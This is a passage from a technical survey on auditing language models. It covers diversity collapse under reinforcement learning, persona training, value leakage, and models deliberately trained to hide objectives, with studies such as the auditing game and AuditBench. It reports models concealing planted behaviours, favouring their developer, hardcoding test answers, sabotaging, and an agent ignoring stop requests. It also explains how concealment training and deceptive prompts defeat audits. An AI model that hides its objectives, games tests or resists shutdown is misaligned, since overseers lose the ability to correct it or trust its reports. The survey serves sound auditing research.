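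d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. Two correct solutions have the same advantage, 1 − P, where P is the model's accuracy, and the rate becomes (1 − P)(p_i − p_j). If a model gives one correct solution 40% of the time, another 20% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise, the rate is (1 − 0.6)(0.4 − 0.2) = 0.08. The more common solution becomes even more common relative to the other, although both get the same reward, because the model tries it more often and so reinforces it more often.

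Sinha and colleagues call collapse an inevitable result of maximising average reward. For equally good solutions, their equation supports a slightly weaker claim, because the pull towards collapse weakens as the model makes fewer errors and disappears when every answer is right. Average reward does not favour narrow output, since a model that always gives one correct solution gets the same maximum reward as a model that spreads its answers over ten correct ones. D'Aliberti and colleagues also attribute collapse to the optimisation process, not the reward.

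Developers can therefore reward exactly the same thing and end up with different amounts of variety. In one remedy, d'Aliberti and colleagues keep one example of every correct solution the model has found and train on all of them equally often. This raised both accuracy and variety at three model sizes. Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which makes a stable balance possible at

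p_i = r_i / Σ r_k

where r_i is the reward for outcome i. In a toy problem with four equally good targets, ordinary training settled on one of them and the corrected version covered all four. *PRISM* (2026) describes another approach, which trains a model to produce varied answers on demand before reinforcement learning begins. An auditor who took variety as proof that a model had not gone through RLVR would be wrong about all of these.

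Preference data can narrow a model too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes part of the collapse to human annotators, who tend to prefer familiar text to unusual text of the same quality, so that training on their choices favours typical answers. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is a textbook-style survey and reports no new experiment on the point.)

Narrow output is also very common. All seven commercial or frontier models that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested produced fewer than 1.5 effective solutions per problem, on problems that had up to 355 solutions. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly, but eight attempts at a graph produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. A feature that nearly every commercial model shows has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for any two objectives, so removing it takes away little evidence.

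### Models can describe a spread they do not produce

Post-training does not seem to erase what a model learned about the range of possible answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, when told to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, answered A in all 200 calls. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, the total variation distance from the target (0 is a perfect match and 1 the worst possible) averaged 0.52 for single answers and 0.03 for descriptions. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model picked 42 in 78% of calls.

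The gap grows during post-training. In OLMo-2, an earlier model from the developer of Olmo 3, the average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference optimisation and 0.442 after RLVR. RLVR added the least of the three. In a separate comparison, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B did much worse than the base model, although the developer describes its post-training as supervised fine-tuning only. Further pre-training on code had no such effect on Qwen2.5. Poor sampling is therefore a reasonable sign that a model has had some kind of instruction tuning, but very weak evidence of which kind.

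Jang, Kim and Lee also scaled the whole post-training update up and down. They took the difference between the weights before and after tuning, multiplied it by a number α and added the result to the base model. The distance for Qwen2.5 was 0.198 with α at 0, 0.459 at 1 and 0.519 at 1.25. Setting α to 0 restores all of the variety but removes everything else the model learned in post-training, so practical methods try to recover the variety while keeping the rest.

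### Four ways to bring variety back

The easiest method is a prompt. In verbalized sampling, a user asks for several answers together with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This relies on the model being able to describe answers it does not sample. Much of the benefit may come from asking for many answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because a plain request to list all the answers did better on simple questions with many correct replies. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 69% of the correct replies with the original verbalized sampling prompt and 90% with the plain request, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 79% and 89%.

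A second kind of prompt change is to alter the format. Chat products wrap each message in a template that marks the user's and assistant's turns. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same tasks both with the template and as bare instructions. Asked for random news, one model wrote almost entirely about science with the template, but about sport, health, politics and other topics without it. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones increased variety only modestly. When each call must return a single answer, as in a simulated survey, Jang, Kim and Lee recommend varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the respondent's description, but changes to spacing and punctuation had no effect.

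Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, changed the model itself by restoring one block of consecutive layers in a post-trained model to its pre-trained values. To choose the block, they asked each candidate version of the model for a random digit or letter from a given range. Among the versions that kept the probability of a valid reply to at least 90% of the original model's, they chose the one with the highest entropy across valid replies. This selected six layers in a Llama model and eleven in a Gemma model. Averaging all the weights of the pre-trained and post-trained versions was less effective, increasing variety on creative writing by 27.3% and reducing quality by 6.0%.

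Fine-tuning on human answers aims at the variety of a particular population. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the collision probability

C(π) = Σ π(a)²

which is the chance that two independent answers from distribution π are the same. They compared four models with human respondents to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. The fourth was close to the human level, and on programming tasks two of the models were more varied than human programmers, so a post-trained model is not always narrow.

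The table compares what each method recovered with what it cost.

| Method | Variety recovered | Cost in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a distribution (Jang, Kim and Lee) | Distance from real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.22 | No separate measure of quality; gives a description of the population, not individual answers |
| Varying the prompt (Jang, Kim and Lee) | The same distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36 | No extra calls; no separate measure of quality |
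| Dropping the chat template (Yun and colleagues) | Higher diversity in 41 of 45 comparisons | Maths and instruction-following suffer when the format differs from the one used in fine-tuning |
| Restoring layers (Zhang, Wang and Soh) | Up 42.5% on creative writing; entropy of correct answers to open questions up 112.7% | Down 2.1% on creative writing; precision down 1.8% on open questions |
| Fine-tuning on human answers (Skobelev and colleagues) | Typical collision rate within 10% of the human level after about 3,000 survey examples | No separate measure of quality |

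The rows use different measures, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable. The evidence that the downside is small is strongest for layer restoration, though it comes only from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Layer restoration needs the pre-trained weights, which the developer always has but an outsider usually does not.

The fine-tuning result is narrower than it sounds. Skobelev and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same surveys, so the experiment doesn't show that variety returned elsewhere, and one model became less varied in early fine-tuning before it recovered. They also prove that

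|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √D_KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the human distribution and q the model's, so a model that imitates the human answers closely enough must match their variety. The reverse does not hold. A population that splits 70 to 30 in favour of a policy and a model that splits 30 to 70 have the same collision probability, 0.58, but hold opposite views. Matching the amount of variety can leave a bias from training in plain sight.

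### Are changes at inference time enough?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing how people use a finished model. Their main evidence is an experiment in which they made the three Think checkpoints answer without reasoning first. If the habit of reasoning had caused the narrowing, this should have restored variety, but on most tasks it did not.

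The paper's own results for summaries include exceptions to its claim that suppressing the reasoning never recovers diversity. Without reasoning, the finished model's semantic diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on summaries of forum posts, most of the way to the base model's 0.353. On one set of news articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model. The quality of the news summaries fell by 48%, however, so part of their added variety may consist of bad summaries.

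The evidence suggests that changing the sampling settings restores little variety. The usual method is to raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token. In some of the tests by Jang, Kim and Lee, the log-probabilities of the top two answers differed by more than 14. Temperature T divides that difference, and a 70–30 split needs a difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so T would have to be about 17. The interface allows at most 2, at which the second answer would appear about once in 1,100 calls. Drawing more samples doesn't help much either. When d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of different solutions levelled off far below the number available, and on Python problems it stayed under 2% of the total.

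Changing the prompt restores variety better, and here the claim is too strong. Yun and colleagues raised diversity in nearly every comparison without changing the weights, sometimes by a lot. One Llama model's semantic diversity on a story-completion task doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. They did not test the corresponding base models, so it is unclear how much of the original variety came back. Jang, Kim and Lee found that rewording prompts also moved the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to those in real surveys, so the added variety was partly realistic. None of these experiments fully restored the base model's variety in a model's ordinary single answers without losing quality. Changes to the weights look more promising for that.

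A prompt, such as the instruction that suppressed goblins in Codex, hides the narrow output only from people who can't run the model without it. An auditor who can only use the finished product, with its template and hidden instructions, sees whatever variety the provider's settings produce. Two measurements of the same model could easily disagree because only one used the chat template.

### The missing experiment

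None of these restoration studies compared what a method could infer about a model's training before and after variety was restored. They measured variety and quality because their purpose was to improve stories, surveys or problem-solving. The effect of restoration on other evidence of training therefore has to be inferred.

Detectors that look for converging answers to training problems would probably be weakened most, because they measure repetition. Traces of a teacher's style might survive a change of prompt or the restoration of a few layers, but fine-tuning on human text could well overwrite them, as text from a second teacher did in the SCOUT experiments. An agent's unwillingness to stop has no obvious connection with variety. If the agent ignores a genuine stop request because training rewarded only finished tasks, giving it more ways to phrase its reply would not make it comply.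 Layer restoration could still weaken such habits by accident. Zhang, Wang and Soh found that quality fell mainly in poems and stories, and they suggest that the restored layers had carried some of the behaviour that people prefer.

Restoration could also expose behaviour that narrow output had concealed. Suppose a model has a habit that appears in one answer in 1,000, and restoration raises this to one in 50. An auditor who takes 100 samples would have about a 10% chance of catching it before restoration and about an 87% chance afterwards. Restoration has had a similar effect on correct answers. Zhang, Wang and Soh selected maths problems that the post-trained models got wrong when they gave their most likely answer, and the restored models found a correct solution more often at every number of attempts from 1 to 64. But a habit that surfaces in this way may come from pre-training, in which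 case the auditor would be wrong to attribute it to the developer's reward.

Researchers could test this directly on a set of models trained for known objectives, including some trained only by distillation. They would make restored versions of each model by prompting, by restoring layers and by fine-tuning. They would then test every version for signatures such as repetition on training problems, the teacher's style and the tendency to stop, and compare each signature's likelihood ratio before and after restoration.

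The comparison would need two controls. First, the researchers should adjust the strength of each method until the restored model performs about as well as the original. Otherwise, a signature might fade only because the model had become worse. Second, they should give some copies the same amount of extra fine-tuning on text no more varied than the model's own. If a teacher's style disappeared from those copies too, the cause would be the retraining, not the return of variety.

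## Does a trained persona hide what earlier training rewarded?

After a model has learned most of its skills, developers often train it to present a persona, a consistent character with its own traits and values. They usually do this to make the product more engaging and better behaved. An auditor who asks such a model about itself learns mostly about the persona, but there is little evidence that a persona removes habits from earlier training. Some researchers have also trained models specifically to conceal a habit. Those models almost stopped describing the habit, but they still had it.

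### How a persona gets into a model

Before post-training, a language model can continue a text in the voice of almost any kind of writer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes, such as traits, values and style. A common hypothesis is that post-training ties the role of assistant to a blend of voices the model could already produce, rather than building the assistant's persona from scratch.

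Companies don't publish the full details of how they train personas. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version of the process and applied it to three small models that had already been post-trained: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They chose 11 personas, including humorous, loving, sarcastic and deliberately misaligned ones, and wrote about ten first-person statements for each. A teacher model answered a set of prompts while acting out the statements, and the small model answered the same prompts in its usual way. They then used preference optimisation to make the small model favour the teacher's answers. Finally, they fine-tuned the small model on 10,000 reflections it had written about its own character and 2,000 conversations it had held with itself.

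An auditor can't rely on asking a model what it is like, because a model that describes itself as easy-going may only be repeating the kind of text that the final stage of training taught it to produce. Maiya and colleagues avoided self-descriptions in their measurements, partly because earlier research had found that these correlate only weakly with how people perceive a model's personality.

They measured trait preferences through forced choices instead. An instruction named two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's question, and a judge model decided which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 such judgements, Maiya and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In the standard version, trait i beats trait j with probability

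1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

where R_i and R_j are the ratings. Traits with equal ratings each win half the time, and a trait that leads by 400 points wins ten times for every loss.

### Three models, one persona

Before persona training, the three models had noticeably different preferences. Qwen favoured being methodical and formal, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was excitable and even anxious. The average rank correlation between their trait ratings was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to 0.87 after all three were trained for the loving persona.

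Persona training weakens inference from traits in two ways. Traits that distinguished the models before training became much less distinctive, so their likelihood ratios moved towards 1. The trait ratings also became more spread out, meaning the models had stronger preferences. An auditor might attribute a strong preference for gentleness to years of reward for pleasing users, when it came from ten sentences and a short round of training. The remaining differences may still contain some evidence of the starting model, since a classifier can often identify a model even after another model has rewritten its answers, but Maiya and colleagues didn't test for this.

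It is also hard to make a model drop a trained persona by asking. Maiya and colleagues told models, for example, to drop any role-play and respond in line with their "real identity", then had a classifier guess the persona from the answer. Personas that came only from a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) often gave way to a generic helpful assistant. Trained personas held up best on average. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the retrained model continued it. The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Before the fine-tuning on self-written text, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen.

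Maiya and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in these results. Models did much of the judging, and GLM 4.5 Air, which judged the trait choices, was also the teacher whose answers the trained models were trained to prefer. Some of the convergence may therefore be towards the kind of answer GLM rates as loving. The trained models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

### What the persona leaves in place

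The persona changed how the models answered more than what they did. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model refused, and so did the caring, sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic versions, each in its own style. This example only illustrates how a behaviour can survive a complete change of style, and the refusals may have come partly from the teacher.

The models mostly kept their skills too. Llama with the loving persona lost between 0.5 and 2.2 percentage points on five standard benchmarks. Qwen's scores changed more, falling from 54.7% to 47.4% on a test of truthfulness and rising from 59.5% to 70.0% on a test of commonsense reasoning. But with the misaligned persona, whose statements encouraged subtly misleading answers, Llama's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. The benchmarks can't show whether the model had lost the knowledge or stopped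 using it, so an auditor who measured only the finished model could underestimate what earlier training had taught.

A model's values may be harder to overwrite than its manner. Minder and colleagues pre-trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. For some models, about 10% of the documents contained short first-person reflections based on a written list of values, and these documents were spread throughout pre-training. For another model, the same reflections appeared only near the end. All the models then received identical post-training, which included first-person reflections in the same persona.

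The models shared a persona, but their priorities still differed according to their earlier training. When Minder and colleagues gave them moral dilemmas that training had not covered, the models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The model with late reflections and the models with none ranked learning and creativity highest. Post-training alone therefore did not determine the models' values.

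The two studies don't contradict each other, because Maiya and colleagues measured the manner that their training directly encouraged, while Minder and colleagues measured choices that no stage of training had targeted. However, the difference that survived in the second study came from pre-training data, not from what a developer had rewarded. A direct answer would require giving the same persona to copies of a model that differed only in their earlier rewards, which neither study did. Such copies could sound equally gentle even if only some of them had been rewarded for obeying requests to stop. The forced-choice test would then find no difference between them, but they might still differ in how often they stopped when asked.

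### Values that the answers do not mention

A persona may include a commitment to honesty and impartiality. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether models' answers lived up to this by changing one detail of a prompt that should have made no difference. In one task, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentions a bet: an estimate above a certain threshold will send money to a good cause, and one below it will send money to a bad cause. A second version of the prompt swaps the causes. The bias is

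average estimate when a high number helps the good cause − average estimate when a low number does

and an impartial model would score zero.

Most models showed some bias. In one example, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly calling it honest. A Qwen model wrote openly in its reasoning that it should aim for the side of the threshold that helped the good cause.

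Other tasks concerned loyalty to a company. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when users were considering investing in Anthropic, their developer, than when they were considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In a grading task, answers from a single model carried the names of different models. All the coding agents gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from a more capable model. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from OpenAI's Codex.

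The method is useful to outsiders because it needs only text and doesn't rely on anything the model reports about itself. The bias may also be hard for a developer to train away. Betley and colleagues point out that it is a difference between average answers to two prompts, so a process that scores one answer at a time can't detect it. For example, an estimate of 36 million spots looks reasonable by itself. But some models showed much less bias than others, so some kinds of training may reduce it.

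It is much less clear what the bias reveals about training. Anthropic's published principles for Claude cover both moral values and how Claude should relate to the company, so the experiments may have detected the intended persona rather than anything it hides. Betley and colleagues didn't vary the training of any model. They also warn against using the results to rank models, because they developed most of the tasks on Claude and because a model that scores zero may either be good at keeping its values out of its answers or have no preference about the outcome.

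In another task, models were told to choose at random between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the one they had said they preferred when asked in a separate conversation. So stated preferences can predict behaviour, but they don't show which stage of training produced it.

### A model trained to hide its objective

None of these personas was meant to deceive an auditor. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built a model with a hidden objective. They started from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a list of 52 invented flaws in reward models, which score answers in place of human judges. One invented flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it didn't belong in the dish.

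Marks and colleagues first trained the model on artificial documents that described these flaws as real. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to reward it for exploiting 47 of the 52, holding out the other five as a test. The model exploited those five as well, which it should not have done if it had learned only 47 separate habits. It also adopted behaviours that were new to it when a news article in the prompt described them as preferred by reward models. This effect was weaker when the article described them as preferred by mathematicians or academic reviewers. Versions of the model that were not trained on the artificial documents showed much less of this.

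Marks and colleagues therefore describe the model as having the objective of pleasing reward models. They use "objective" for a goal that a model's behaviour consistently serves across many settings, including new ones. This need not match the training objective, but here the two were close because the reward in training came from a simulated reward model with the invented flaws.

The model sometimes admitted the reason for its behaviour when asked, so further training discouraged these admissions. Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. To succeed, they had to attribute its odd behaviour to flaws in reward models and identify more than 90% of the 52 flaws.

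| Team | Access | Researcher-hours until the key discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Found the objective |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Found the objective |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Found the objective |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | More than 70 without it | Found less than 15% of the behaviours and not the cause |

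A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activations into features that people can try to interpret. The first two teams used these features to find the artificial documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the documents in their sample of the training data. Team 3 studied the model using only prompts and answers, which gave it terms to search for in the data. All three successes therefore depended on training data that a company would rarely give to outsiders. The first team may not have needed the model, because Marks and colleagues later did a simple search of the data for text similar to the team's prompt, and one of the documents ranked 20th in the results.

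Team 4's position was closest to an ordinary outside auditor's. The team noticed a lot of strange behaviour, and the model even rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. But the team couldn't rule out that the developer had trained each quirk separately, because fifty-two rewarded habits and one general objective would look much the same in ordinary conversations.

A test using only prompts and answers could have separated the two explanations, because the experiment with invented news articles needs nothing more. But Team 4 would first have had to suspect that reward models were involved, and it had no particular reason to. Marks and colleagues think Team 4 could have solved the puzzle in principle. Team 3 had got the model to mention an "Oxford study" of reward models by writing the opening words of its answer for it (prefilling), and a direct question about that study produced the full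 list of flaws.

According to Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, four teams are too few to support strong conclusions about their relative performance. This applies especially to the team without data, since there was only one.

### Why another character gave the secret away

Marks and colleagues also tried making the model write as someone other than the assistant. In one version, the model wrote both sides of a conversation, including the user's questions. In another, it continued a plain text about an assistant that behaved strangely. The table gives the share of texts that revealed information about the reward-model flaws. Its last column is a calculation from these rates of how many samples an auditor would need for a 95% chance of at least one revealing text, using

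n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

where p is the rate.

| Who is writing | Revealing texts | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| The user, as the model imagines them | 1.2% | About 250 |
| A narrator describing the assistant | 11.4% | About 25 |

All the characters come from the same weights, so the information the assistant uses to choose its behaviour is also available when the model writes as somebody else. The training against admissions covered only replies in the assistant's voice, so it made admissions less likely there but not necessarily elsewhere. This explanation doesn't require the model to have several minds.

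These rates would probably be lower in a realistic case. The model was trained on the artificial documents after its normal training, which made text about reward models unusually easy to elicit. Even with an empty prompt, the model produced revealing text 2.4% of the time. Team 3 had tried that method during the game but overlooked the brief mentions in its samples, so an auditor also has to recognise the clues.

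Training a model not to admit its objective can also affect what it reveals when writing as other characters. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with the same artificial documents, but with preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. Before the training against admissions, having the model write as the user or as a narrator often exposed its objective. Afterwards, both methods failed almost completely, although the training had not targeted them. Automated questioning also failed, even when the questioner was given the secret objective.

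Sheshadri and colleagues took 100 samples with each method. If writing as the user still had a true success rate of 1.2%, there would be a 30% chance of seeing no successes, so the replication doesn't prove that this method works worse on Llama than it did on Claude. The failure of narration is stronger evidence of a difference, because a method with a success rate of 11.4% would almost never fail 100 times in a row. The cause is uncertain, because the two experiments used different models and training methods, and technical problems had cut short the original training against admissions.

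Llama exploited the flaws at about the same rate after it stopped disclosing them. For example, it still added irrelevant film recommendations and quoted the populations of countries in brackets. An auditor could observe these habits but could no longer get an explanation from the model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that was active both when the model exploited a flaw and when it processed the artificial documents. But they already knew what to look for, and the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, so it is unclear whether a blind auditor would have understood it.

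### Fourteen behaviours and 56 models

One hidden objective is a narrow basis for judging auditing methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, showed up in almost any conversation. Others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or uncritically praising anyone who works at Anthropic, appeared only in particular circumstances.

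They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents that described the behaviour without demonstrating it. They then trained each model not to confess, meaning not to state its hidden behaviour when asked about something else, using one of two methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on answers without confessions. The second, KTO, also trained the model away from examples of confessions. The combinations gave 56 models.

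Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that before this last step, KTO, models trained on conversations confessed in about 9% of tests and models trained on documents in about 51%. KTO reduced these rates to about 1% and 2% but, as in the auditing game, left the behaviour in place. All 56 models still displayed their planted behaviour more often than ordinary Llama did.

An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it ended each investigation by making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

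| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling answers, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
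| Steering internal activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most effective tools needed no access to the weights, although commercial services don't always let users prefill answers or prompt a model without the chat format. Most of the benefit came from trying many different prompts. In two thirds of the investigations where the investigator had to write its own inputs for plain-text continuation, it never used the tool. Extra evidence could also do harm, because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

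The same 14 behaviours were much easier to find in some types of model than in others, depending on how the developer had planted and concealed them. Plain-text continuation with generated prompts succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of models that had learned from documents, perhaps because the task resembles their training. Average success across the tools was 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and then gone through KTO, and no tool improved on ordinary chat with these models by more than 2.1 percentage points.

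An auditor can't calculate a likelihood ratio from these success rates. Nine of the ten guesses could be wrong without affecting the score, and measuring a false positive rate would require the same investigation of models with nothing planted in them. A smaller study, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), did include such models. It reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic without concealing it, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Two harmless models are too few to estimate the method's false positive rate.

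Concealment can also happen without retraining. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) found that system prompts alone could lead several auditing methods to confident wrong answers. However, they tested only two narrowly trained models, refined the prompts using feedback from the auditor, and did not let the auditor combine evidence from several queries.

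### How realistic are planted behaviours?

In some respects, a planted behaviour is easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. The artificial documents stated the secret outright, so the model had learned sentences that it could later repeat. Marks and colleagues expect that real objectives will often come from a mixture of influences and that no training document will state them. OpenAI's goblins are a good example, because the company didn't know what it was rewarding, so no document could have given the model an explanation to repeat. In AuditBench, models that had seen only demonstrations confessed much less often than models that had read descriptions, even before any training against confessing.

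Narrow training may also leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model on one behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its internal workings, which could make tools that inspect activations seem more effective than they are. A habit built up over a long period of reinforcement learning on thousands of different tasks might be more diffuse.

The planted objectives are harder to uncover because the models were deliberately trained not to confess them. A developer who rewards an agent for finishing tasks has no obvious reason to train it not to discuss this, and ordinary persona training doesn't target such admissions. Team 4's failure is therefore better evidence about a developer or model that is hiding something than about a typical product.

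AuditBench also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because its models learned their behaviours by imitating conversations or absorbing documents, without any reward for the behaviour itself. An auditor who guesses correctly in AuditBench has therefore identified what a model does, not what its developer rewarded. One of the 14 behaviours was writing code that contains the expected answers to a test instead of solving the problem. The AuditBench models learned this habit by imitating examples, but rewarding a model for passing tests could also teach it. An auditor who discovered the habit would need further evidence to tell which kind of training had produced it.

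The auditing game is closer to the real problem because it involved a reward and because Marks and colleagues checked that the model applied what it had learned to new cases. Their checks are a better guide for outside auditors than the search for confessions. Auditors could similarly test the agent that earned reward only for finished tasks by staging genuine stop requests in unfamiliar kinds of work and varying whether stopping prevents it from finishing. If the agent ignored requests mainly when stopping would prevent it from finishing, that would be evidence for the suspected objective, whatever the agent said in its persona about accepting correction. The result would still depend on the agent treating the staged work like any other work.

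## What is lost when log-probabilities or reasoning traces are withheld?

Suppose an auditor shows a model a half-finished job and a genuine request to stop, and asks it to reply with one word, "stop" or "continue". A reply of "stop" could come from a model that always stops or from one that would continue 2% of the time. The auditor can tell the two apart immediately from the log-probability of "continue". Without it, the auditor can ask the same question thousands of times and count the replies, which takes far more compute but usually works. A hidden reasoning trace is harder to replace, because the auditor can't reconstruct it from the final answers, however many they collect.

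### What a log-probability adds

A sampled answer shows only which token the model produced at each step. Log-probabilities also show how likely the other tokens were, and the log-probability of a longer text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

An interface can report log-probabilities for text the model has just written or for text the auditor supplies. Log-probabilities for the model's own text are enough to measure a small leaning towards "continue", but any test that scores a benchmark solution or another model's writing needs them for supplied text. The tests for training data did no better than guessing on the WildTrace benchmark, so losing them is less serious.

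Experiments on hidden prompts indicate how much more information probabilities carry than text alone. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from another model's output. Using the probabilities from 64 steps of Llama 2 Chat's answers, it recovered 51% of the prompts word for word, while a method that used only text recovered 21%. On prompts from an unfamiliar source, the rates fell to 13% and 1%. This matters to auditors because a hidden instruction can cause or suppress a habit that they would otherwise attribute to training. However, the probability-based method needs the probabilities of thousands of tokens at every step, far more than commercial interfaces normally list.

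### The price of sampling instead

If the model answers "continue" with probability p, the share of "continue" in n independent answers has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and lands within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. To get within a margin m, the auditor therefore needs

n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/m²

samples. For a probability of 2% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.0196/0.000004, or about 18,800 samples. One reported log-probability would do the same job.

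The next table keeps the margin at a tenth of the probability and adds the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once.

| True probability | Samples to see it once | Samples to measure it to within a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 380 |
| 2% | 150 | 18,800 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 384,000 |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 384 million |

An auditor needs far fewer samples to find out whether a behaviour ever occurs than to compare its rate in two models. At the standard prices for GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), even 18,800 samples for one question would cost only about $100, assuming 200 tokens per prompt and 500 per answer. Taking the same number of samples for each of 1,000 questions would cost about $100,000.

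A test that needs to score someone else's text can't replace log-probabilities with a count of how often the model produces that text, unless the text is short. If a model gives each token of a 100-token passage a probability of 50%, it will write the whole passage about once in 10³⁰ attempts. With access to log-probabilities, the tester can add up those of the tokens to get 100 × log 0.5, or about −69.

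Sampling also shows the model's output only after the provider's settings have been applied, so the measured frequencies may differ from the model's own probabilities. One such setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total. If that total is 0.98, "stop" reaches it alone in the example above, and "continue" never appears however often the auditor asks. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, suspected that the company had fixed top-p at 0.98 for some models, which nobody outside OpenAI can easily check.

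Log-probabilities have a weakness of their own when a model reasons before it answers. The probability of answer a to prompt x is then

p(a | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(a | x, z)

where the sum runs over every reasoning trace z that the model might write. Suppose 2% of the traces end in a decision to carry on, and that after any given trace the model is almost certain what to say. The log-probability of the final word will then show near certainty every time and reveal almost nothing about the 2%. The auditor has to sample many traces anyway. So a single log-probability replaces 18,800 samples only when the model answers directly, and the most capable commercial models increasingly don't.

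### The leak of 2024

Log-probabilities can also reveal how a developer built a model, which gave providers a reason to restrict them. In its last step, a typical model computes

ℓ = W h

where h is an internal list of d numbers, W is a fixed matrix and ℓ contains a score for each token in the model's vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can produce. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand, so the scores can vary in only d independent ways. Two groups showed independently that this pattern was visible through commercial interfaces that reported log-probabilities or let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely (token biases).

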